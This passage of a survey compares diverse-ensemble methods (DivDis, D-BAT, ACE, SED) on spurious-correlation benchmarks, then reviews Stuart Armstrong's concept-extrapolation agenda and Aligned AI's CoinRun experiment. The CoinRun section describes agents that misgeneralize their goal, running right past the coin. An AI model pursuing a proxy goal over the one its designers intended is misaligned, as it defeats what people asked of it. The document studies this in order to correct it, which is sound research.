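Averaging two confident heads that disagree gives a probability of about 0.5, which reflects the disagreement but doesn't select a class. Averaging works better when the members follow roughly the same rule and make different mistakes. Shamsi and colleagues averaged several versions of a classifier that they had made to diverge during adaptation, and gained between 1 and 4 percentage points over earlier methods on corrupted images. When the members follow rival rules, averaging weakens the influence of the right one. In Rubinstein and colleagues' experiment on ordinary Waterbirds, averaging DivDis's members gave a worst-group accuracy about nine points below that of the best member.

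Weighting the heads is a compromise between averaging and selection. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) gives head k a weight proportional to exp(−L_k), where L_k is its number of errors on the labeled target examples. With two heads, one label on an example where they disagree produces weights of 73% and 27%. Three such labels that all favor the same head produce weights of 95% and 5%. If both heads are fully certain of their predictions, the weighted average always gives the same answer as the head with more weight, so weighting differs from selecting one head mainly when there are many heads or when they are unsure.

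In the main test, an ensemble of 100 heads had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. A plain average of the heads was right 87.1% of the time. Weighting the heads using one labeled example for each kind of task lowered accuracy to 86.5%, while using ten raised it to 89.7%. The best possible weights, chosen with the test labels, gave 93.1%. One label per kind of task was evidently too few to rank 100 heads that had not been explicitly trained to disagree.

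Weighting heads by their error counts also worked better than weighting them by cross-entropy. If a head gives a probability of 0.001 to an example's label, cross-entropy multiplies the head's weight by 0.001, while an error count multiplies it by about 0.37. One wrong label can therefore eliminate a good head under cross-entropy. On one set of questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer, ten labels gave an accuracy of 71.3% with error counts and 62.3% with cross-entropy.

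Weighting the heads can't produce a rule that none of them has learned. On four datasets with real-world shifts, including wildlife-camera photographs and satellite images, weighting the heads did no better than averaging them equally. In a small artificial task, fine-tuning overtook weighting once there were many labels.

The remaining option is to abstain and ask a person when the heads disagree. If one of the heads has learned the intended rule, every unanimous answer is correct, even if nobody knows which head that is. Abstention is therefore attractive when mistakes are serious and the right head is uncertain. If every head is wrong in the same way, though, the system will give a wrong answer without asking anyone.

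Abstaining takes more human work than selection if it continues indefinitely. At a spurious ratio of 0.9, an animal head and a ground head disagree on 10% of photographs, so a service that handles 10,000 photographs a day would send 1,000 of them to a person. Larger ensembles abstain more often. If animal, ground and weather vary independently and each has a head, all three heads agree on a quarter of the photographs.

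Labels and human judgment work well together, because each answer from a person is also a label for a disputed input. The system can start by asking about every disagreement, as query by committee does. It can then update the heads' weights with each answer and ask less often as one head's weight grows relative to the others. When a decision can't wait for a person, the system needs a default that is acceptable whichever head is right. A hospital could treat a disputed X-ray as a possible collapsed lung until a radiologist reviews it, and a robot could stop moving when its heads disagree.

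## What the benchmark results show, and how to read them

Training for disagreement helps most on benchmarks where researchers made the correlation perfect and supplied unlabeled images in which it did not hold. On unaltered data, the gains range from large on tissue images to almost none on household items. On the ordinary version of CelebA, DivDis performs much worse than an older method that needs no unlabeled images.

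Seven benchmarks supply most of the evidence:

- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In the test images, half of each kind appear on land and half on water. Waterbirds-CC (for complete correlation) is Lee and colleagues' version without the mismatched training images.
- CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 annotated attributes. The ordinary task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature.
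- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" in the second sentence are a spurious sign of contradiction.
- MNIST-CIFAR is the set of digits joined to cars or trucks.
- Colored MNIST shows handwritten digits in color. In Pagliardini and colleagues' version, each of the ten digits has its own color in the source data and a random color in the test data.
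- Camelyon17 asks for tumors in images of lymph node tissue from a hospital that supplied no training labels.
- Office-Home covers 65 kinds of household and office items, and the test images are ordinary photographs.

The name CelebA-CC covers several tasks. Lee and colleagues pair a slightly open mouth with lipstick (CC-1) and attractiveness with smiling (CC-2), among other pairs. Daniels and colleagues use hair color and gender, so CelebA-CC figures from the two papers are not comparable.

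### Results from the DivDis and D-BAT papers

In this table, the first four rows give worst-group accuracy and the rest give average accuracy. Every ensemble has two predictors.

| Benchmark | Method | How the predictor was chosen | Ordinary training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | DivDis | 16 target labels | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC-1 | DivDis | 16 target labels | 57.0% | 85.6% |
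| CelebA-CC-2 | DivDis | 16 target labels | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | DivDis | 16 target labels | 22.8% | 71.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | DivDis | 1 target label | about 50% | over 75% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | D-BAT | Labeled validation set | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Colored MNIST | D-BAT | Labeled validation set | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Camelyon17 | DivDis | 16 target labels | – | 90.4% |
| Camelyon17 | D-BAT | Labeled validation set | 80.3% | 93.1% |
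| Waterbirds | D-BAT | Labeled validation set | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Office-Home | D-BAT | Labeled validation set | 50.4% | 51.1% |

The extra labels do not explain DivDis's result on Waterbirds-CC, because an ordinary ensemble of two models with the same selection step reached only 36.0%, while guessing would give 50%. Two methods designed for incomplete correlations also did badly there. JTT, from *Just Train Twice*, trains a network and then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. It reached 26.5%. Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of training for the worst group, reached 47.1%. On CelebA-CC-2, however, these two methods reached 59.8% and 61.3%, within nine points of DivDis.

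The gain on Waterbirds-CC looks smaller against other groups' baselines. Ordinary training scored 7.0% in Lee and colleagues' experiments, 30.1% in Benoit and colleagues', and 46.4% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025). The 2025 paper also reports 61.5% for Learning from Failure, which trains two networks side by side and gives the second more weight on examples that break the first one's rule. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that such methods must fail under complete correlation, because no example breaks the rule. The 15-point improvement over ordinary training suggests that their claim is too strong for real networks, perhaps because some images stay harder than others during training.

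DivDis is still 21 points ahead of that result, but it used unlabeled images, which Learning from Failure doesn't. In one of Benoit and colleagues' experiments, the best network for DivDis reached 70.5%, which would reduce the lead to nine points. The evidence that DivDis helps under complete correlation is strong, but the 75-point gain is specific to one baseline.

On Camelyon17, D-BAT and DivDis nearly tied when both used unlabeled images from the validation hospital, with D-BAT scoring 88.8% ± 1.4 and DivDis 90.4% ± 1.8. D-BAT's higher score of 93.1% isn't a fair comparison with DivDis because it used unlabeled images from the test hospital.

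Both results beat most other ways of using unlabeled images. Lee and colleagues list five, with accuracies from 67.7% to 86.7%. The best is NoisyStudent, which trains a network on labels that an earlier network produced. The baseline varies between papers here too, with ordinary training scoring 80.3% in Pagliardini and colleagues' experiments and 68.4% in Teney and colleagues'. That difference is about as large as D-BAT's gain.

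The Office-Home gain of 0.7 points could easily be chance. Over six runs, the standard deviations were 1.0 points for ordinary training and 0.7 for D-BAT, so the gain is about 1.4 standard errors. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that in medical imaging, claims based on differences of about 1% are very likely to be false once underspecification adds even slight variation, whatever the size of the test set. Averaging the two D-BAT models also gave a gain of 0.7 points, with 52.7% compared with 52.0% for two ordinary models.

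Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on the chest-drain problem:

| | AUC, patients with a drain | AUC, patients without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Training on the network's own labels | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 0.902 | 0.737 |

DivDis closed about a tenth of the gap between the two groups of patients. Overall accuracy rose from 88.3% to 93.4%, but accuracy depends on the threshold for calling an image diseased. Overall AUC, which doesn't depend on that threshold, rose only from 0.828 to 0.836. Some patients without a drain were in the training data, so the correlation was incomplete. A collapsed lung may also be hard to see without the drain, which a disagreement term can't fix.

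### Ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA

On the ordinary benchmarks, the methods' ranking depends on how the researchers chose each method's settings. Lee and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy under two ways of choosing them. The first picks the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on labeled validation data, which requires group labels. The second uses average accuracy and needs no group labels.

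| Benchmark | Settings tuned on | Learning from Failure | JTT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 78.0% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | Average | 44.1% | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 77.2% | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| CelebA | Average | 24.4% | 40.6% | 55.0% |

With group labels for tuning, JTT beats DivDis slightly on Waterbirds and by 26 points on CelebA. Without them, DivDis leads on both. DivDis's advantage on these benchmarks is therefore that it needs less information, but its 55% on CelebA is still a poor score for a task with two labels.

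The composition of CelebA probably explains the failure. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists the sizes of the training groups:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Dark hair | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond hair | 22,880 | 1,387 |

In CelebA, nearly all blond people are women, but most women have dark hair. A rule that labels every woman blond and every man dark-haired would get 45% of the training images wrong, whereas labeling by background in Waterbirds gets only 5% wrong. No rule based only on gender comes close to fitting CelebA's source labels, so DivDis has no clean pair of rules to separate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the heads won't become diverse if only one function can reach a low training loss.

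The unlabeled images don't help much either, because only 182 of the 19,867 people in the validation set are blond men, about the same share as in the training set. JTT can give extra weight to the 1,387 blond men in the training data, many of whom its first network probably misclassifies, so it doesn't need a second rule or new images.

### ACE against DivDis and D-BAT

Daniels and colleagues compared all three methods on six completely correlated datasets: a simple grid of points, images of digits joined to images of clothing, MNIST-CIFAR, and two-label versions of Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC. They ran each configuration with three random seeds. Their main measure is accuracy on both concepts, such as bird and background, minus the accuracy of ordinary training.

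The ranking of the methods depended on the mix rate, as described in the earlier discussion of target data. On the three realistic datasets, ACE with an assumed mix rate of at least 0.5 roughly matched or beat the other methods in worst-group accuracy at nearly every true mix rate.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis predicted the bird and the hair more accurately than the background and the gender. This is odd because, in each dataset, both features fit the source labels equally well, and ordinarily trained models rely more on the spurious one. The heads may have combined the spurious feature with something else.

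ACE had an advantage in this comparison because Daniels and colleagues used whichever version of its loss (for balanced or unbalanced groups) suited each dataset. The choice makes a large difference, and a user who didn't know how common the disagreeing groups were in the target data could choose the wrong version.

The benchmarks also include ordinary Waterbirds, where a few training images break the correlation between bird type and background. The last column gives the results for a second head trained on background labels instead of bird labels.

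| | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group | Bird, worst group, with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 | 50.3% ± 5.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 | 66.9% ± 3.2 |
| ACE, mix rate at least 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 | 54.3% ± 8.8 |
| ACE, mix rate at least 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 | 75.6% ± 7.0 |

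ACE's clearest advantage over DivDis is on the background, where it scores 18 points higher. One of its heads learned the background, which suggests that the two features were well separated. Daniels and colleagues also describe ACE's worst-group accuracy as substantially higher than DivDis's, but the evidence is weak because the difference is 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 4.9 from three runs of each method.

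In tests by Daniels and colleagues, background labels raised D-BAT's average accuracy on the birds benchmark from 60.2% to 89.6%. This fits the criticism that D-BAT depends on its first model learning one feature cleanly. However, Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% on the same benchmark without such labels, after training each model for 300 passes through the data. Daniels and colleagues allowed five passes in total for D-BAT's two models, so their 60.2% result may mostly reflect too little training.

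DivDis's worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds also varies between papers. Lee and colleagues reported 85.6%, Daniels and colleagues reported 67.7%, and Rubinstein and colleagues reported 87.2% for the best of four predictors. For D-BAT, Rubinstein and colleagues reported 78.3% and Daniels and colleagues reported 33.1%. Differences this large between runs of the same method make it risky to rank methods by figures from separate papers.

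### SED and the others on ImageNet

Rubinstein and colleagues built their ImageNet ensembles on a mostly frozen vision transformer pretrained on a larger set of images. They tested the ensembles on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they are hard for a ResNet. The plain ensembles in the comparison had no disagreement term, and their members differed only in training settings such as the learning rate. The table gives the accuracy of each ensemble's averaged predictions.

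| | Predictors | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 37.9% | 44.7% |
| Plain ensemble, varied settings | 5 | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| DivDis | 5 | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| D-BAT's loss | 5 | 37.8% | 45.2% |
| SED | 5 | 43.0% | 48.7% |
| Plain ensemble, varied settings | 50 | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| SED | 50 | 50.6% | 53.8% |

DivDis did worse than a single network on both test sets, and D-BAT's loss made little difference. Both methods trained on unlabeled images from ImageNet-R itself, so a lack of test-like data can't be the reason. Even when test labels were used to choose each ensemble's best member, DivDis scored 35.8% on ImageNet-A and D-BAT's loss scored 36.6%, compared with 38.5% for the plain ensemble. On heavily corrupted images, averaging gave 40.2% for DivDis and 40.3% for D-BAT's loss, slightly better than the plain ensemble's 39.0%.

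This test is harder for the two methods than the ones in their own papers. ImageNet has no single known shortcut to separate from the intended rule. D-BAT's models were also trained in parallel, which Pagliardini and colleagues advise against, instead of one after another, and the frozen layers limited what new features a predictor could learn. The results don't contradict those on Waterbirds-CC, but they are a good reason not to add a disagreement term to a large classifier by default.

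SED's lead also depends on the network. With a smaller frozen network, a ResNet-18, SED and a plain ensemble both scored 20.8% on ImageNet-R. Part of SED's lead may come from comparing only one random pair of models per batch, which Rubinstein and colleagues noticed sometimes improved results even without a disagreement term. With five models, comparing all pairs in every batch lowered SED's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 48.1% to 44.9%.

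### Where the benchmarks stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these benchmarks, mostly in their ordinary form. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA as widely used. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses Waterbirds and CelebA to test models that match images with text and need no training on the task. Daniels and colleagues' 2025 study appears to be the latest to compare DivDis, D-BAT and ACE directly.

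When group labels are available, older methods remain hard to beat. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists worst-group accuracies for Group DRO of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, all higher than any DivDis result on the same ordinary benchmarks. Someone who can label the groups in the training data, and has examples of every group, has little reason to train for disagreement.

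Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, report strong results with very few unlabeled images. They fit ten simple classifiers to random subsets of the source data, then train a final classifier to do well under the worst mixture of the ten and under small changes to the target images' features. The source data contain three of a benchmark's four groups, and the target data are the remaining one. On Waterbirds, the method had only 56 unlabeled target images. Accuracy on the target group was:

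| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned with a few target labels | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO, trained with target labels | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

The 87.3% and DivDis's 82.4% come from different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show an improvement. Kim and colleagues did not test DivDis or D-BAT, and their source data still include landbirds on water, so bird type and background aren't completely correlated. A bigger problem is that every target image in their Waterbirds test shows a waterbird on land. A classifier that always answers "waterbird" would score 100% on it but have a worst-group accuracy of zero in Lee and colleagues' test.

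Papers use the name Colored MNIST for different versions of the benchmark, so their scores can't be compared directly. Ordinary training scores 0.9% in the Colored MNIST column here and 12.3% in Pagliardini and colleagues' version. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), it scores 69% with 500 training examples and 90% with 2,000. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a version with five classes. D-BAT's 90.2% is impressive because its baseline of 12.3% is close to the 10% expected from guessing. In the version that *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* uses, 90.2% would be about the same as ordinary training with 2,000 examples.

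### Checks before comparing two results

A reader should first check which methods had unlabeled images that resemble the test images. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE usually did, while JTT, Group DRO, SED and ordinary training don't use unlabeled images. The share of the unlabeled images that break the spurious correlation also matters, and it can differ even between papers that name the same dataset. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a Waterbirds validation set in which half the birds of each kind appear on the mismatched background. *Whitening Improves Robustness* describes one in which only 60 of 1,199 images are mismatched. The spurious ratio would be 0.5 in the first set and 0.95 in the second.

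Oracle selection can make an ensemble look better than it is. Suppose several ordinary networks differ only by chance, and their worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of 10.2 points, as in Daniels and colleagues' Waterbirds runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two will be about six points above average and the best of four about ten. A fair comparison therefore gives ordinary training the same number of attempts and the same selection step. Lee and colleagues made this comparison on Waterbirds-CC, using the ordinary ensemble that reached 36.0%.

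Oracle selection does less harm when one of two heads is far better than the other, because a few target labels would be enough to identify the same head. Daniels and colleagues used test labels to match heads to concepts, and Rubinstein and colleagues reported both the best member and the average. Pagliardini and colleagues chose between models with labeled validation images, which for Waterbirds and the digit datasets came from the test distribution. This procedure is realistic but uses many more target labels than the 16 that DivDis needs.

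Tuning can matter as much as the method. Tuning without group labels lowered JTT's score by 24 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. *DDB* (2025), for example, tunes every setting on worst-group validation accuracy, so a user without group labels shouldn't expect to match its results. Daniels and colleagues tuned all three methods without target labels, but they mainly used a validation loss that they consider less suitable for DivDis and D-BAT, which may have favored ACE.

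*Discovering Latent Groups* sorts earlier methods by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. This is helpful, but DivDis doesn't fit the scheme well because it needs unlabeled target images and a few target labels instead of group labels. Readers therefore have to compare all the data and labels each method received.

The number of runs matters as well as the spread. Pagliardini and colleagues averaged three to six runs, depending on the dataset, and Daniels and colleagues averaged three. Three runs are plenty for a gap of 46 points with standard deviations below two, as on Waterbirds-CC, but too few for D-BAT's 33.1% with a standard deviation of 23.4. Some papers also leave out runs. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) excludes 33 of 200 because their worst-group accuracy was too low, though it repeats the analysis with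 them included.

Small groups add noise that repeated training can't remove. With 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set, a measured accuracy of 55% has a standard error of almost four points. The mostly matched Waterbirds validation set has only 13 waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by nearly eight points. Tuning on a group this small partly selects settings that scored well by chance.

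Figures copied from older papers can hide all these differences. The JTT results of 86.7% and 81.1% appear without error bars both in Lee and colleagues' table and in the 2025 table with the Group DRO results. *SAGE* (2026) ran its own method and ordinary training three times but took the other results from their original papers. *Calibration Beats Robust Training* reports large gaps between its ResNet-50 results and published ones, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable because its training setup and test data differ.

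Who ran the comparison also matters. The DivDis, D-BAT, ACE and SED papers each present their own method as the best overall. Benoit and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, found that whether DivDis or D-BAT ranked higher depended on the target data and the network.

Finally, the benchmarks differ in whether the researchers created the correlation. In Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC, MNIST-CIFAR and Colored MNIST, they created it by deleting, joining or coloring images, and they knew that the target data would separate the two features. Nobody arranged this for Camelyon17, Office-Home or the chest X-rays. The gains were 8 to 13 points for D-BAT on Camelyon17, less than one point on Office-Home, and 0.02 in AUC on X-rays of patients without a drain. For a hospital deciding whether to use DivDis, the X-ray result is a better guide than the Waterbirds-CC result.

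## Applying the method to an agent's goal: concept extrapolation and CoinRun

The benchmarks so far all test classifiers. The main attempt to apply the same idea to an agent's goal is a 2023 experiment by the Oxford company Aligned AI in the video game CoinRun. The company trained an agent on levels where two goals earned the same reward, derived both goals as candidates, and relied on a human to choose between them. The agent then got the coin in 72% of new levels, compared with 59% for an ordinary agent. The experiment is part of a larger agenda of Aligned AI co-founder Stuart Armstrong, who considers this kind of ambiguity the central problem of AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

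### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Armstrong uses "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down in a new situation, and "concept extrapolation" for extending those concepts to the new situation. His examples in Filan's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* range from a car painted a new color, which is obviously still a car, to revolutions in physics such as relativity, which slightly changed physicists' concept of energy. A concept can also have several successors. The everyday idea of temperature led to both a precise quantity in physics and the study of how hot or cold things feel. Armstrong speaks of "value extrapolation" when somebody's goals depend on the concepts.

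Armstrong has a mathematical version of concept extrapolation, in which a model of the world is a set of features and a probability distribution over their values. For example, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature, while a newer model describes atoms bouncing around. Someone can translate between the two models and compare their predictions. If the predictions match, the newer model only refines the older one, and if they don't, the older concepts need repair. Armstrong told Filan that this framework can describe any change of concepts, but that it's as easy to construct cases where extrapolation fails as cases where it succeeds. He wasn't sure the framework was useful except as an aid to thinking.

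The practical proposal is close to the diversify stage. When new data show that two features no longer go together, the system should generate several candidate meanings for its goal. Armstrong's simplest example has images of a zero above a zero, labeled "zero", and a one above a one, labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could also use any single curve of either digit. If the unlabeled images include a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the top and bottom digits. If they instead mix the left and right halves of digits, other features become the candidates. The unlabeled data therefore determine which candidates are useful.

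Once the system has its candidates, it can ask a person to choose or act conservatively and pursue all of them. Armstrong described asking a person as a stopgap that works while AI systems are much less intelligent than people. He thought getting the right candidate onto the list was harder than choosing it, and Benoit and colleagues concluded the same about classifiers.

### "Necessary and almost sufficient"

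Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI, a benefit corporation. According to the EA Forum, it launched in February 2022. Armstrong claimed in *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022) that value extrapolation is necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer* bases the claim on "morally underdefined situations", in which existing human values don't settle what to do.

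In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session from March 2022, Armstrong gave the example of people showing a superintelligent AI videos of happy people to explain what kind of world it should preserve. The AI might conclude that it should make people happy, or that it should produce more such videos. The second reading fits the training data better, but Aligned AI wanted an AI that would still consider the first and pursue both. Armstrong told Filan that an AI with a good model of the world should find the reading about real people fairly easily, and much more easily than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said he believed this strongly but hadn't proven it.

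Value extrapolation is plausibly necessary, at least in a weak sense. An AI system that acts in new situations needs some way to apply its goals there, and even an instruction to have little impact requires a judgment about which impacts matter. The claim that it is "almost sufficient" is harder to assess. The founding post's justification is that value extrapolation lets AI systems "draw correct conclusions from imperfectly defined human data". If that is what the term means, solving value extrapolation comes close to solving alignment by definition, and the claim provides no evidence that the problem is easier in this form.

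### Objections and replies

Several readers of the founding post asked what was new. One, who had followed Armstrong's work for years, asked why an approach that people had long disagreed about should work now. Armstrong answered that the problem was central to alignment and that the company had succeeded in generating some key concepts, but he didn't point to a specific result. Others thought value extrapolation was the same as coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to build an AI around what people would want if they knew more and had more self-control. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's proposal idealizes a person and derives the values from that person, while value extrapolation carries features and concepts from one model of the world to another and can begin without any knowledge of human psychology.

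Another reader asked how anyone would know that the problem had been solved. Armstrong first answered that it would take theorems about the algorithm's inner workings, and that watching its behavior would not be enough. Asked for details, he compared the problem to planning a moon landing in 1968, when engineers could test many parts separately. For value extrapolation, he wanted success in every situation that people can fully test, such as running a school according to a list of moral principles. He also wanted well-supported theory for extreme situations, and evidence that people had tried to break the method and failed. The reader replied that alignment researchers already aim for most of these things, and doubted that the theory was achievable. Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't very novel.

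Armstrong had also cited people's skill at extending their values. A commenter objected that people do this well when they live among many similar agents and gain from cooperating with them, and that little is known about how well they would do otherwise. Armstrong said he didn't put much weight on that argument. When asked whose way of extending values the company would use, he said it would first look for a solution acceptable to one person and generalize from there.

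One participant in the question-and-answer session imagined an AI that had learned people's preferences only from an empty room with a chess board. Nearly everything outside the room would be new to it, and people couldn't review it all. Armstrong replied that an AI that knows how easily values go wrong will behave much more cautiously. The participant then asked what a cautious AI would do, since acting could harm values it doesn't know about and, however long it waited, there might be more of them to learn. The session includes no answer, but the question is fair because choosing cautiously between candidate goals helps only if one of them is right.

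Filan raised the problem of candidate goals that are opposites. Bitcoin's transaction record, the blockchain, grows longer every day, so every day differs in one respect from all earlier days. Someone's past behavior fits both the goal "I want a high bank balance" and the goal "I want a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and then a low one". Armstrong's first suggestion was to combine candidates conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms, so that no single goal is neglected. Filan pointed out that this can't work when one candidate is the exact opposite of another. Armstrong conceded this and said that conservative combination was a placeholder for a full method.

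He then argued that odd candidates tend to cancel out, because for each one that suddenly reverses a value there is another that doubles it. The cancellation is only partial. If "unchanged", "doubled" and "reversed" have equal weight, the average is (1 + 2 − 1)/3, or two thirds of the original value. With only "unchanged" and "reversed", the average is zero, as Filan noted. Armstrong's final answer was that a system should start by assuming that values don't reverse without a reason, because candidates that do are more complex, human values rarely behave like that, and most people would reject the idea if asked. This is sensible, but the result then depends mainly on the assumption, and the averaging contributes little. Diverse classifiers depend on a similar assumption about which rules training favors.

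*On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) raises a more general worry. Soares expects that at some point an AI system's capabilities will suddenly extend to many new areas and its alignment won't extend equally well. Armstrong responded in the interview that gains in capability can be seen as changes in the system's model of the world, so the system's goals can keep up if it updates them whenever that model changes. This describes what a solution would have to achieve, and the company's experiments tested it only on a very small scale.

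### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI started with images because they were easier than agents. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022) introduced HappyFaces, a set of face photographs, each with a word written across it. In the labeled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has the word "SAD". The unlabeled images contain all four combinations of expression and word. The task is to train two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word.

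The benchmark measures performance at different mix rates, the share of unlabeled images in which face and word conflict. Its score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on images where the four combinations are equally common. A score of 75% is easy to get, because two copies of a classifier that reads the word would be right about the word every time and about the expression half the time.

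The company's unpublished method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, which closes 70% of the gap between that easy score and a perfect one. Its average over mix rates from 0% to 30% was 90.3%. The company compared its method with DivDis, which works best at a mix rate of around 50%, well outside that range.

One commenter observed that the task looked like ordinary clustering. A program could sort the unlabeled images into four groups and use the labeled images to recognize two of them, the smiling "HAPPY" faces and the unsmiling "SAD" ones. Adding one of the remaining groups to each would give one classifier, and swapping those two groups would give the other. This procedure works only if the designer already knows that there are exactly two features. The commenter suggested that real cases of splintering might need more than two classifiers.

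Another commenter asked what would stop contestants from cropping each image so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the word. The company answered that this would be cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of what the features are. The first commenter replied that anyone buying a safety product would want it to contain such knowledge. The company agreed that engineers should contribute it, and described the benchmark as a toy model of a tool that would monitor a deployed system and help those engineers when features that occurred together in training no longer do.

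### How the CoinRun experiment worked

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. The level ends if the agent touches either hazard or after 1,000 steps. The coin is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right end learns to go right, and runs past the coin when it is somewhere else.

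The ambiguity has the same structure as the one in the cow photographs. The agent may be at the coin, at the right end, at both or at neither, but the training levels contain only the last two cases. The agent earns a reward when it is at both and none when it is at neither. Four rules fit this data: reward the agent for being at the coin, at the right end, at either, or only at both.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, knew of no earlier work that had used diverse predictors in reinforcement learning. Their procedure had six steps:

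1. Train the agent on levels with the coin at the right end. Record which situations earn a reward and which don't. Each record contains the last two frames, which show how the agent is moving, and a gray bar whose shade encodes its action.
2. Let the agent explore 50 levels with the coin in a random place, moving mostly right. Save the first 50 time steps of each level, for a total of at most 2,500. The agent gets no rewards here.
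3. Run the company's algorithm, ACE, on both sets of records. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin.
4. Show a person one image that scores highly under each candidate, and ask which image shows success.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 time steps on levels with a randomly placed coin, using the chosen candidate as the reward.
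6. Test the agent on 50,000 different levels of that kind.

For comparison, they trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end. They also tested a baseline that chose randomly among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. A fourth agent, which they called prudent, maximized the average of the two candidate rewards instead of having a human choose between them.

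| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the baseline | Levels in which it missed the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-right baseline | 55.50% | – | 44.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points | 40.87% |
| Average of both rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points | 34.58% |
| Human choice of reward | 71.70% | 16.20 points | 28.30% |

The baseline scores high because the coin often lies on its path. Armstrong and colleagues therefore compare margins over the baseline, and their "more than four-fold improvement" is the ratio of 16.20 to 3.63, or about 4.5. The agent with the human choice got the coin in 21% more levels than the standard agent and missed it in 31% fewer.

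Subtracting the baseline is reasonable, because reaching the coin by accident is no evidence of the agent's goal. But the ratio of the margins is very sensitive to the baseline when one margin is small. If the baseline had scored 50%, the same two agents would have shown a 2.4-fold improvement. The difference of 12.57 points between the two trained agents is a more stable measure.

With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels could shift a score by only a few tenths of a point. Armstrong and colleagues report a single score per agent and no repeated runs, so the effect of chance in training can't be estimated from their scores.

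The prudent agent's 65.42% is almost exactly halfway between 59.13% and 71.70%. An agent trained on the "right end" candidate would presumably score about as well as the standard agent. If so, picking one of the two candidates at random would give the same result on average as maximizing both. The prudent agent's advantage is that it avoids the bad outcome of a wrong pick. Averaging the candidates also weakens the incentive to turn back for the coin. If each candidate gives a reward of 1 for success, an agent that reaches the right end without the coin already has half of the possible reward.

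### Does this solve goal misgeneralization?

The paper is subtitled *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, and the experiment provides evidence that the agent's goal changed. In one level, the standard agent jumps against the right wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, while the retrained agent goes back for the coin. In another, where monsters stand behind the coin, the standard agent stays at the left, while the retrained agent goes straight to the coin and gets it before the monsters come near. These are single examples, but together with a gain of more than 12 points they make it hard to argue that the agent merely got better at going right.

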